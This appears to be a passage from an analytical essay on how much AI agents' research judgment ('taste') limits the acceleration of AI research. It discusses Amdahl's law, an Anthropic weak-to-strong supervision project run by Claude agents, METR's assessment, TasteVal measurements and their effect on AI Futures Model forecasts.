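Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster AI makes that work. If AI makes half of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole gets only about twice as fast.

Anthropic's reply in effect uses a different value of f, putting direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people still do 5 percent of the work and the rest becomes 100 times faster, research as a whole becomes about 17 times faster. On this view, research could accelerate a great deal even if models never developed good taste.

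The share of research time spent choosing experiments may not stay small, however. If agents can run 100 experiments in the time that one used to take, somebody has to choose 100 experiments. Either people spend more of their time choosing, or the agents choose and their judgment matters. Amdahl's law also covers only time, so it leaves out the computing power wasted on badly chosen experiments. And a training run takes the same amount of time whether a person or an agent chose it.

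Anthropic's best example is a project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance (0 percent) and that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100 percent). Two researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

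The agents had far more working time than two people have in a week, so the comparison doesn't isolate judgment. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The project shows how much agents can do with a reliable score, while the shadow evaluations tested them without one, so the two results don't contradict each other.

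METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress had already doubled in speed, which fits both positions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, a twofold speedup could happen even if work that AI can't speed up, including people's decisions, made up nearly half of the total. The two sides' predictions would differ clearly only at a speedup of perhaps five or ten times.

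*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of judgment will soon hold back research. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check whether METR examined judgment separately.

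Manish Shetty of METR classifies optimization by depth, which is a different distinction from the one between judgment and execution. Shallow optimization tunes the settings of a known method, moderate optimization adapts a known method to a new problem, and deep optimization requires new ideas. Shetty and his coauthor Cunningham treat the ability to propose new ideas as key to self-sustaining acceleration.

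Jaffe and Sherburn class TasteVal's gains as mostly shallow and moderate, so they warn that the trend might slow. On that reading, models have mostly become better at judging which known method to try next. But the human experts invented nothing either, and many improvements at AI companies may also come from choosing well among known methods. If so, shallow and moderate judgment would be enough to keep progress going for some time.

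### What TasteVal's rate does to a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate into the AI Futures Model, in place of the forecasters' indirect estimate of how quickly taste improves.

In the model, better taste produces better AI systems, which have better taste. A *taste-only singularity* occurs if this loop alone keeps b, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, below 1. The model uses TasteVal's result to set how much taste improves for each gain in general ability. At 4.6 index points per doubling, the loop is much stronger than it would be at 15.7.

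| Forecast | Before | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |

In December 2025, the forecasters reported that b was below 1 in 38 percent of simulations. The starting figure of 51 percent is higher, so TasteVal's rate isn't the only input that can change the forecast substantially.

Jaffe and Sherburn describe the new figures as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The calculation assumes that the trend since December 2025, which covers only nine months, will continue. It also assumes what they call rate transfer, meaning that judgment improves as fast per index point in real AI research as it does on TasteVal, even if models aren't equally good at both. The test with hidden scores gives rate transfer some support, because both models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency,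 but it covered only four tasks.

The calculation also treats experimental judgment as all of research taste. Suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental judgment and the ability to choose good problems, and that problem choice doesn't improve. Overall taste would then double every 9.2 index points instead of every 4.6, slightly above TasteVal's interval of 3.1 to 8.8. If problem choice improved at half the rate of experimental judgment, overall taste would double every 6.1 points. TasteVal doesn't test problem choice, so it can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.
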